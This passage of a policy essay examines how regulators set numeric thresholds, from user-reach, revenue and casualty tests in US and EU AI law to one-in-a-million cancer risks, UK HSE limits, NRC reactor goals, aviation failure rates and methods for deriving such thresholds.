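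Röttger and colleagues reject easier sources of data because download counts and search trends measure popularity and are easy to manipulate, and people who answer surveys often don't know which model they are using. They expect the threshold for reporting to be in the thousands of users and the one for systemic risk in the millions, but they don't give exact figures because nobody has the data. They suggest making companies report for several months before choosing the thresholds, which is a more careful procedure than the one behind most numbers in AI law.

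A threshold based on user numbers would still leave gaps. If the reporting threshold were 5,000 users and a thousand start-ups each had 4,000 users of the same model, four million users would go unreported. According to the study, a few large companies are likely to serve most users, which would make this gap small. A harder problem is that the AI Act regulates models, and one product can use several. A chatbot with 30 million users split equally among six versions of its model has only 5 million users per version, although all six may share the same bias. The number of users is also known only after release, so a threshold based on it can't require testing beforehand.

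Reach also has little to do with the gravest risks. Röttger and colleagues write that it "does not plausibly cause catastrophes" by itself, although the harms it does cause are almost certainly happening already. The number of users matters somewhat for deliberate misuse. If one person in ten million would try to make a weapon with a model's help, a model with 45 million users would have four or five such users, and one with 45,000 would probably have none. But catastrophic misuse requires a capable model, and a single group with a stolen copy of one is enough.

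A model designated because of its reach would also take on duties written mainly for other dangers. The four main risks in the draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined all come from advanced capabilities. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, does nothing about political bias, though developers could include tests for bias in the general risk reports they must write.

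### Revenue

California's SB 53 classifies companies first by computing power and then by revenue. A company that has trained a model above the law's compute threshold, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

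The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The amended law instead uses $500 million in revenue, as California's does. Neither state's law includes a reason for that amount.

There is a good case for attaching duties to companies instead of models. A company decides how to guard its computers, whom to let use an unreleased model, and whether employees can report a danger without losing their jobs. Those decisions affect all its models. The duties can also apply before a dangerous model exists, and they continue when one version replaces another, so regulators don't have to settle which operations belong to which model. Revenue is a convenient measure because accountants already track it, and it indicates which companies can afford to comply. A safety program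 that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue at a company on the threshold, but half at a company with $10 million in revenue.

But revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world and still not count as large. New York's original measure would have included it, because the laboratory would have had to spend that money on computing. A developer that gives its models away could also stay below $500 million in revenue indefinitely. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose revenue grows from $400 million to $4 billion during a year remains exempt from the heavier duties until the next year.

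The Digital Markets Act deals with a similar problem by accepting market value as an alternative to turnover. According to its preamble, a high valuation can reflect a company's expected future position even if current turnover is low. American legislators could copy that method, although the European figure of €75 billion would be too high to cover many AI start-ups. They could also apply the revenue test only to expensive duties. SB 53 already does some of this, since smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

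### Deaths and damage

The state laws also put numbers on the harm they are meant to prevent.

| Text | Deaths and injuries | Damage | Role of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of such harm |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, before amendment | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of such harm |
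| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Sets which risks a large developer's safety framework must address |

None of the three texts explains its figures, and two of them imply different dollar amounts per person harmed. SB 53 treats $1 billion in damage as equivalent to about 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $20 million per person. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act implies $10 million per person. If either legislature had calculated its figures from a value for preventing a death, it would presumably have distinguished deaths from injuries.

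The numbers are also only part of each definition. SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of several things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Thirty separate incidents that each killed ten people, 300 in total, would not count. The gradual harms that Röttger and colleagues describe would not count either.

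A severity threshold classifies outcomes, but a developer has to make decisions about risks, which also have probabilities. Suppose a developer is worried about two kinds of cyberattack that its model might carry out on its own. The first would shut down a hospital network, kill 50 people and do $990 million in damage. The second would cause a chemical leak that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody. SB 53's thresholds are *more than* 50 people killed or seriously injured, or *more than* $1 billion in damage. The first attack falls just below both thresholds, while the second just exceeds the one for deaths and injuries.

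| | Hospital attack | Chemical leak |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 50 killed | 51 injured |
| Meets SB 53's severity threshold | No | Yes |
| Chance per year (invented) | 1 in 20 | 1 in a million |
| Expected casualties per year | 2.5 deaths | 0.00005 injuries |

The hospital attack is far more urgent, yet only the chemical leak could count as a catastrophic risk. In practice this anomaly often matters less than the example suggests, because an attack that can kill 50 people can usually kill 60, and a developer that prepares for the larger attack will have prepared for the smaller one. It matters most for accidents that can only kill a limited number of people, such as the crash of a single bus.

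SB 53 describes probability only in words. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability for a material risk. One developer could treat a one-in-a-million chance as material and another could disagree, and both could defend their reading. This does limited harm in SB 53 because the definition mostly determines what a company has to write about, so including one risk too many only adds a few unnecessary pages.

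The same gap would have mattered more under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of the defined harm. Suppose a developer estimated a one in 10,000 chance that its model would contribute to 100 deaths. That many deaths would be serious enough to count, but whether the developer could release the model would depend on whether a one in 10,000 chance was unreasonable, and neither bill set a number for that.

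## Tolerable-risk figures in public health, nuclear power and aviation

The state AI laws define catastrophic harm without specifying how probable it has to be. Regulators of chemicals, reactors and aircraft have put numbers on probability for decades. Their figures look alike because each is one chance in some large number, but they measure different things. One is a person's lifetime risk of cancer from a single substance, another is the risk of death in a year, and others apply to a year of running a reactor or an hour of flight.

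### One in a million

*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces the one-in-a-million figure to a request the US health secretary made after a cranberry scare in 1959. Shortly before Thanksgiving, small amounts of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in American cranberries, and the secretary advised people not to buy any. The secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels. The institute's director asked Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician, how many laboratory animals it takes to establish that a substance is safe.

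Mantel needed a definition of "safe", so in a 1961 article he and Ray Bryan assumed, for the sake of discussion, that a safe dose gives a person a 1 in 100 million chance of developing cancer. When someone asked Mantel how he had chosen the number, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

A risk of 1 in a million is too small to measure in animal experiments. If researchers give a substance to n animals and none develops a tumor, they can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 1 in a million would therefore take about 3 million animals without a tumor, and showing that it is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million. Instead, researchers give large doses to far fewer animals and extrapolate to smaller doses. Suppose 10% of animals develop tumors at a dose of 1 milligram a day, and the risk is proportional to the dose. The dose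 with a risk of 1 in a million is then 100,000 times smaller, or 10 billionths of a gram a day.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a figure because farmers were giving cattle a carcinogenic growth drug, diethylstilbestrol. A 1958 law allowed no residue of such drugs in meat. But a laboratory can only report that it found none, so the FDA had to decide how small an amount its tests should be able to detect. Its 1973 proposal used Mantel and Bryan's 1 in 100 million. In the final rule of 1977, the FDA changed this to 1 in a million, which it called the maximum lifetime risk that is "essentially zero". The FDA had asked for comments on the choice of a threshold, but it received only two on the proposed rules. Kelly gives no reason for the hundredfold change.

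To comply, a manufacturer would estimate from animal tests the dose that carries a 1 in a million risk, then supply a method that can detect residues at that dose. The figure set how sensitive the laboratory test had to be. The FDA stated that it was not an acceptable level of residue, but other agencies later used it as one. Kelly compares the figure to the limit of a speedometer that can't show whether a car is completely still. An official might reasonably treat anything below one mile per hour as stationary, without meaning that one mile per hour is the fastest safe speed.

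By 1991, the people using the figure no longer knew where it came from. Kelly asked the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace and many others, and none could document its origin. One person thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another had assumed that people liked the phrase. Kelly worked for a toxicology firm and thought cleaning up waste sites to this level cost far too much, but her account of the figure's origin doesn't depend on that opinion.

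American regulators often accept risks above 1 in a million. Under its 1990 rules for hazardous waste sites, the EPA uses 1 in a million as a "point of departure" but generally accepts risks up to 1 in 10,000. Kelly cites a review of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators were in practice accepting risks of about 1 in 10,000.

The 1-in-a-million figure is easiest to defend for one exposed person. About one American in three develops cancer at some point, so an extra risk of 1 in a million raises a person's chance from 33.3333% to 33.3334%. But the number of people exposed also matters. If all 330 million Americans had that extra risk, it would cause about 330 cancers. If only the 1,000 neighbors of a waste site had it, it would probably cause none. Reducing those neighbors' risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would prevent about 0.1 cases, so a $5 million cleanup would cost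 about $50 million per cancer prevented.

### The UK's limits for individuals

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expresses its risk limits as a yearly chance of death. It first published them for nuclear power stations in 1988 and explained its reasons more fully in a 1992 edition, which is on the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) website. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries.

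| Risk of death per year | Use | Reason given in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant | Ten times lower than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | Proposed at a public inquiry, and achievable for a new station |
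| 1 in a million | Level below which a risk is "broadly acceptable" | About the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

HSE treats a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A risk between that limit and 1 in a million is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

The limit for workers has the best evidence behind it. Accident statistics suggested that offshore oil workers, coal miners at the face and roofers had risks near 1 in 1,000, and that only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots had higher ones. HSE set a lower limit for the public because workers know about the risk and have some choice, while a plant's neighbors have none and may include unusually vulnerable people. Those are good reasons for a lower limit, but they don't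 show that it should be ten times lower. The public limit happened to match the risk of dying in traffic, which HSE pointed out afterwards.

HSE's 1 in a million is also a risk per year, whereas the FDA's is for a whole lifetime. Over a 70-year life, HSE's figure adds up to about 1 in 14,000. A risk that only just counts as "broadly acceptable" in Britain is therefore 70 times as high as one the FDA called "essentially zero".

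A company can show mostly by measurement that a nuclear plant complies during normal operation. HSE estimated that each millisievert of radiation gives a person a 5 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer. This estimate is based on data from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and patients treated with radiation, and assumes that risk is proportional to dose. A worker who received 20 millisieverts every year would have an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, which is the upper limit. Britain was then reducing workers' annual doses to 20 millisieverts or less. Workers wear devices that record their dose, and inspectors can check the records. People living nearby receive doses too small to distinguish from natural radiation, so regulators limit the plant's discharges instead.

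The inspector at the inquiry into a new reactor at Hinkley Point suggested that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE rejected this limit because a company could too easily lower the average by counting office staff who never go near the reactor.

### As far as reasonably practicable

HSE acknowledged in its 2001 document that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, about 1 in 15,000 in mining and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, all far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE had set that limit with the hardest-to-control activities in mind, so most companies could meet it without doing anything.

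Most of the pressure to improve safety comes from the duty to do what is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), an English court held that an employer must compare a risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the effort and expense of averting it.

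Suppose 100 workers each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed in a year, and a new guard on their machines would halve that risk. The guard would prevent 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.2 over 20 years. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the benefit is about £200,000 if future benefits aren't discounted. If the guard costs £150,000, the employer clearly has to install it. The employer probably still has to at £300,000, because a cost 50% above the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, but doesn't have to at £20 million. HSE sets no fixed multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and whether the company can afford the guard is irrelevant.

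Few companies do this calculation for every hazard. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, such as guarding the moving parts of a machine, whatever the estimated risk. HSE also sometimes acts when the average risk is below the broadly acceptable level. The average risk to the public from gas fires, explosions and poisoning was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but HSE took action against landlords who skipped safety checks because their tenants faced a higher risk.

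HSE also sets a stricter limit on the same risk when avoiding it costs less. It advises local authorities against new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of its limit for people who already live near one. Its reason is that refusing permission for new houses is relatively cheap, while making an existing site safer can be expensive.

The framework is still in use. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on reasonable practicability and moving the 2001 framework to new web pages, but it does not intend to change the framework's principles. Some safety engineers are unhappy with how industry uses the numbers. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues titled a conference paper *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

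### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk doesn't restrict how many people one accident can kill. Regulators therefore also use FN-curves, graphs of how often accidents kill N or more people, for each value of N.

HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where many people lived near industrial installations. HSE studied the risks there, the companies made improvements, and Parliament discussed the results. Ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

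The number therefore comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island. HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of casualties, but that number isn't based on a comparable decision about a particular place.

The limit should become stricter for larger accidents, but one point on the graph doesn't determine how much stricter. A common form for such a limit is:

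F(N) = C / N^a

Here *F(N)* is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people, *C* is a constant, and *a* determines how fast the limit tightens as *N* grows. If the limit passes through HSE's point and *a* is 1, accidents that kill 500 or more people may happen at most once in 50,000 years. If *a* is 2, the limit is once in 500,000 years. The choice of *a* can't be based on accident statistics alone, because it requires deciding whether one accident that kills 500 people is worse than ten that kill 50 each.

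British nuclear inspectors had a similar scale for reactors. For an accident that could give the most exposed person a dose of 1,000 millisieverts, they aimed to reduce the chance to 1 in a million per reactor-year, so far as was reasonably practicable. For a larger release of radioactive material, the figure was 1 in 10 million.

It is also hard to decide whether a limit should apply to each plant or to all plants together. If it applies to each plant, the total risk rises with every new one. In 1988 HSE suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole program of reactors. By 1992 it favored a limit for each plant, partly because companies propose power stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. HSE estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely to kill hundreds of people as the installations at Canvey Island.

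### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the Three Mile Island accident. It wanted nuclear power to add very little to the risks people already faced, so it set two objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying from all other accidents. The risk of dying from a cancer that the plant causes should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer due to all other causes.

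According to statistics at the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives allow 0.1% of each rate, which is about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for death from cancer. The 0.1% is a judgment about what is small enough to ignore.

Checking a plant against these objectives requires estimates of how it might fail, where the wind would carry the radioactive material and how quickly people would leave. The NRC's staff came to use two simpler measures instead. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which enough material escapes to kill people before they can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

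Multiplying an accident's yearly frequency by the chance that it would kill a given person gives an annual risk that can be compared with the original objectives. If a large early release gave an average person within a mile of the plant a 3% chance of prompt death, one release in 100,000 years would mean an annual risk of 3 in 10 million, which is below the objective of 5 in 10 million. If core damage gave an average person within ten miles a 1 in 250 chance of fatal cancer, one such accident in 10,000 years would mean an annual risk of 4 in 10 million, which leaves some room for error below the objective of 20 in 10 million.

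The NRC developed these proxies for large water-cooled reactors, and they transfer less well to other designs. In a reactor whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt, "core damage" has no obvious meaning, and a small reactor may not contain enough radioactive material for a large release.

### Estimating the risk of a reactor accident

Engineers estimate how often a reactor will have a serious accident by listing everything that could go wrong and multiplying probabilities along each chain of failures. HSE's 1992 document gives a simplified example. The main pumps that supply water to the boilers fail about once in 100 years, according to experience with similar systems. The reactor should then shut down, and the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 times. The chance of both in one year is:

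1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million

HSE judged this remote enough to need no further precautions, unless whatever disabled the pumps could also affect the shutdown system. For example, if one pump failure in 100 is due to a fire, and such a fire has a 1 in 10 chance of also disabling the shutdown system, the chance of losing both to a fire is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a hundred times the original estimate.

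Human error is harder to include in these calculations than equipment failure. Analysts have reasonable data on slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but not on operators who misunderstand what the plant is doing. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the signals and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, they disabled one safety device after another to run a test. HSE concluded that good design could keep such factors from raising the probability of a large release as much as tenfold. In 1988 it had calculated the probability of an uncontrolled release as about 1 in a million a year. To allow for what it could not quantify, it estimated that the true figure was between that and 1 in 100,000.

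The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. At one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about two cases. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima make five, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This rough check doesn't prove that the estimates for modern American plants are wrong, because the reactors differed in design and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. But because the meltdowns had a common cause, an analyst who had multiplied the chances of three separate meltdowns would have greatly underestimated the chance of all three happening.

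### American changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise all its regulations. One result is Part 53, a new licensing route meant to suit many kinds of reactor, which the NRC announced on March 25, 2026 (NRC, 2026). Applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC finds acceptable (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The applicants themselves propose the metrics and the target values (Mondaq, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*).

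The 1986 objectives are not binding requirements under Part 53, though the final rule still refers to them. The Breakthrough Institute complains in *Part 53* that this leaves no clear definition of "safe enough". An applicant with an unusual design gains flexibility but, as is usual with a standard rather than a rule, can't be sure in advance which number will satisfy the NRC.

The executive order also asked for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to keep safety assessments focused on credible risks. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would sort possible events by how often they are likely to begin. Designers would analyze the more frequent events with traditional cautious methods and rarer ones with realistic assumptions. They could ignore the rarest events unless another regulation covers them. In slides from an August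 meeting, the NRC estimated a December 2026 date for the final rule.

How often an event begins is another proxy, but it can differ greatly from how often the event leads to an accident. In HSE's example, the pumps fail once in 100 years, but an accident follows only once in 10 million years. An earthquake that strikes once in a million years and always wrecks the reactor would be more dangerous, although it happens 10,000 times less often than the pump failure. The NRC considered using the frequency of whole chains of events instead, but decided against it because applicants would typically need a full risk assessment, which the existing rules don't require.

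A separate proposal would remove the American duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which resembles Britain's test of reasonable practicability. According to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026), the NRC would keep its scientific model of radiation risk. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that people would receive more radiation just to save the industry money (UCS's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026)). British experience suggests that removing such a duty can matter more than changing the limits, because if companies are already well below a limit, only the duty gives them a legal reason to go lower.

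### One in a billion per flight-hour

Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard for failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". The probability of such a failure should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators reached this number by working backwards from the accident record:

1. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
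2. Failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours.
3. A new design should do no worse than that.
4. An aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic.
5. Dividing the allowance equally gives each of them 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

This derivation is unusually clear, so it is easy to see where it might be wrong. The accident rate and the share due to systems came from experience, but the number of conditions, 100, was assumed so that the risk could be divided before engineers had analyzed a particular aircraft. If a complicated design had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be one accident per million hours, equal to the original rate from all causes combined. Dividing the risk equally is also only a convenience, since some failures are much easier to prevent than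 others.

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 1 in a billion flight hours by test flights. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers instead estimate the rate by combining data on components, much as nuclear engineers do. If each of three independent flight computers fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is, which gives some protection if an estimate is wrong.

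Software doesn't fit this method, because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. An error is in every copy from the start and appears whenever the right conditions occur, so three computers running the same program may all fail together. Regulators therefore require stricter design, review and testing for programs whose failure would be more serious, and don't ask manufacturers for a software failure probability.

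The result also depends on which failures the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had classed a false activation of that system as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. The limit of 1 in a billion therefore didn't apply to that failure.

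The aviation limit of one in a billion applies to each failure condition per flight hour, while the 1 in 10,000 for core damage applies to each reactor per year, so the aviation standard is not 100,000 times stricter. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, with 100 failure conditions all at the limit, has a 3 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic system failure, which is three times the figure for core damage. This compares only the standards, since real aircraft may do much better than the limit. It also leaves out the consequences. A plane crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, while a reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable.

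### What makes such figures usable

In each of these settings, the regulator has defined the event it wants to prevent. Core damage in a reactor, a plane crash and a worker's death are all easy to recognize, so analysts can agree on what to count even if they disagree about how likely it is. Classification can still go wrong, as it did with the 737 MAX, but investigators could identify that mistake afterwards because the category had a definition.

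The estimates also start from data. Aviation has the best data, with many millions of flights and a record of each serious accident. Nuclear engineers have few accidents to study but long experience with pumps, valves and power supplies. The evidence is weakest for low doses of carcinogens, where the estimate depends heavily on how researchers extrapolate from large doses in animals. That may be why the FDA's figure worked better as a specification for a laboratory test than as a definition of acceptable risk.

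A regulator can also refuse permission. A drug maker, reactor operator or aircraft manufacturer has to present its case before it may sell or operate anything, and officials can ask for the assumptions behind its calculations. If regulators lacked these powers, a company could choose the most favorable estimate and declare that it had met the limit.

The people at risk also face other risks that statisticians already measure. HSE could therefore compare the risk from a nuclear plant with the risks of traffic and dangerous jobs, and the NRC could set its safety goals at 0.1% of the ordinary risks of dying from accidents and from cancer. These comparisons work because the harm is of a familiar kind, a death among many others in a society that continues to function. They would be much less useful for judging an event that could kill most of the population, the kind of event that some proposed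 limits on AI risk address.

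## Methods for deriving a threshold

Most regulators who limit risk appear to have copied their figures from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. This has led to some agreement on the risk to one person, which many of them limit to 1 in a million per year. There is hardly any agreement on accidents that kill 1,000 people, for which the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Anyone who wants to copy one of these figures therefore needs another method to choose among values that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

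| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing error costs | The probability of harm at each value, and the cost of each kind of mistake | The probabilities are often unknown |
| Cost-benefit analysis | All the effects of each possible threshold in money, including a value for preventing a death | It ignores who bears the risk and who benefits |
| Comparison with accepted risks | Records of the risks people already take | People may never have agreed to those risks |
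| Relative threshold | A ranking or index that somebody keeps up to date | It follows the ranking or index, not the danger |
| Deliberation or negotiation | Participants who represent the people affected | The result depends on who takes part |

### Minimizing error costs

Suppose a regulator wants some developers to report on their AI models before release, and has to decide how much training compute should trigger the duty. There are 100 models. Each report costs $1 million to write and review. A review always finds a serious flaw if there is one, and the developer can then fix it cheaply. A flaw that nobody finds does $20 million of damage. The regulator's experts estimate how common flaws are at each level of compute (all these figures are invented):

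| Training operations | Models | Chance that each is flawed | Expected number of flawed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 25 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Below 10^24 | 50 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

A report is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw, multiplied by $20 million, exceeds $1 million. The cut-off is therefore a 5% chance, and the best threshold is 10^25. The regulator can check this by adding the cost of the reports to the expected damage from missed flaws at each possible threshold, then repeating the calculation with one input changed at a time. The totals are in millions of dollars.

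| Threshold | Original figures | Missed flaw costs $200 million | Report costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 92 | 920 | 92 |
| 10^26 | 57 | 525 | 102 |
| 10^25 | 37 | 145 | 262 |
| 10^24 | 52 | 70 | 502 |
| Reports on all models | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

If a missed flaw does ten times as much damage as estimated, the best threshold falls to 10^24. If reports cost ten times as much as estimated, the regulator should not require any. 10^25 remains the best of these thresholds as long as a missed flaw costs between $10 million and $50 million, so smaller errors matter less.

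The method depends most on the experts' estimates of how common flaws are. Regulators could estimate how common ordinary software faults are by reviewing a random sample of models, including small ones, but they can't do the same for a disaster that has never happened.

### Putting a value on preventing a death

Cost-benefit analysis can supply the $20 million if, for example, an undetected flaw kills two people on average and preventing each death is worth $10 million. Economists usually derive the value of preventing a death from what people would pay for safety. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* defines the benefit of a public program as the sum of the most that each person affected would pay for it. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

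The analyst then adds the rule's other effects, estimates the net benefit of each possible threshold and picks the one with the highest. These effects can change the result. If every report also delayed a useful model, costing its users and developer $3 million, the total cost of a report would be $4 million. The cut-off would then rise to 20%, and the best threshold would rise to 10^26.

Few regulators have derived a limit this way, but Koessler and colleagues name the maritime industry as an exception. Its regulators started with aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record. They calculated aviation's revenue per death, using company revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. If airlines earned $5 billion per death (an invented figure), a ship that earns $10 million a year would be allowed an expected 0.002 deaths a year, or one every 500 years.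 Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because many of its benefits, such as scientific advances, may not appear in anyone's revenue.

A more basic objection is that adding up costs and benefits ignores who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so sending him is better by this calculation. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to expose one man to that much risk.

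Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, also finds current forms of quantified risk assessment inadequate, but acknowledges that they can help identify ways to reduce risk more with the same resources. Cost-benefit analysis is probably most useful for rejecting thresholds that are expensive and prevent little harm. It is less suited to deciding whether one group may endanger another.

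### Comparing with risks people already accept

A regulator can also allow a new technology to be about as dangerous as the things people already live with. The best-known attempt at this is Starr's 1969 paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. Starr assumed that society had arrived at acceptable balances between benefit and harm by trial and error, and that these balances could be inferred from accident records. For each of several activities, he estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars per person, then plotted one against the other. He drew separate curves for voluntary activities and for those that people can hardly avoid, such as using electricity. In principle, a regulator could then estimate a new technology's benefit and read the acceptable risk off the relevant curve.

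Starr reported that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. By that rule, people would accept about eight times the risk from a technology with twice the benefit.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would allow about 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would allow about 64 times the risk. The involuntary curve rested on only three points (cars, airlines and electric power), because Starr had placed a fourth, natural hazards, without estimating any benefit. The two curves also crossed, so the data did not support a constant ratio of 1,000 between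 them.

The data points themselves were uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. If acceptable risk scales with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000. They noted that Starr had included proper caveats, which people citing his results often left out.

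A deeper difficulty, which better data would not remove, is that people can put up with a risk without agreeing to it. A family may live beside a dangerous road because it can't afford to move, or because nobody told it about the danger. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) argues that when a central authority imposes risks, the most promising justification is the consent of the people affected. But the authority can't obtain actual consent from a large population, so MacLean turns to what a reasonable person would agree to.

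Hansson explains that requiring actual consent would fail because everybody could block everybody else. Anyone in your town could forbid you to drive, and you could forbid them to heat their houses with coal. Hypothetical consent isn't much easier to use, because reasonable people follow different rules for deciding under uncertainty. Hansson instead proposes that people may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. That criterion doesn't produce a number, but regulators can check whether it is met before they borrow one. Drivers endanger each other and nearly all of them benefit from driving, so the risk of dying in traffic is a doubtful benchmark for a technology that endangers people who gain nothing from it.

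### Ranks and indexed values

To set a relative threshold, the rule-maker decides what should stay constant and lets the number change. The constant could be a share of the population, the purchasing power of a sum of money that rises with inflation, or a rank, as in the proposal to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced AI models.

A regulator with enough staff to review ten of the 100 models can rank them by training compute and review the top ten. These are all five models above 10^26 and five from the next group, and on average 2.1 flawed models escape review. With the original figures, the total cost is $52 million, compared with $37 million for a threshold of 10^25. If a missed flaw costs ten times as much, the best threshold falls to 10^24, for a total cost of $70 million. Under the rank, the regulator still reviews ten models, and the total cost is $430 million. A rank therefore keeps the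 workload steady, but the regulator has to notice for itself when the danger has changed.

Indexing has the narrower purpose of stopping a threshold from drifting. British businesses must register for value-added tax (VAT) once their turnover reaches a threshold, which the government froze at £85,000 in 2017 and raised to £90,000 in 2024. An accounting firm quoted in City AM's *UK firms deliberately halting growth to dodge VAT* calculates that the threshold would be £115,000 if it had kept up with inflation. As prices rise, a frozen threshold gradually extends the rule to smaller businesses without anyone deciding that they need it. Indexing prevents this, but it preserves the original value whether or not there was a good reason for it.

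### Deliberation and negotiation

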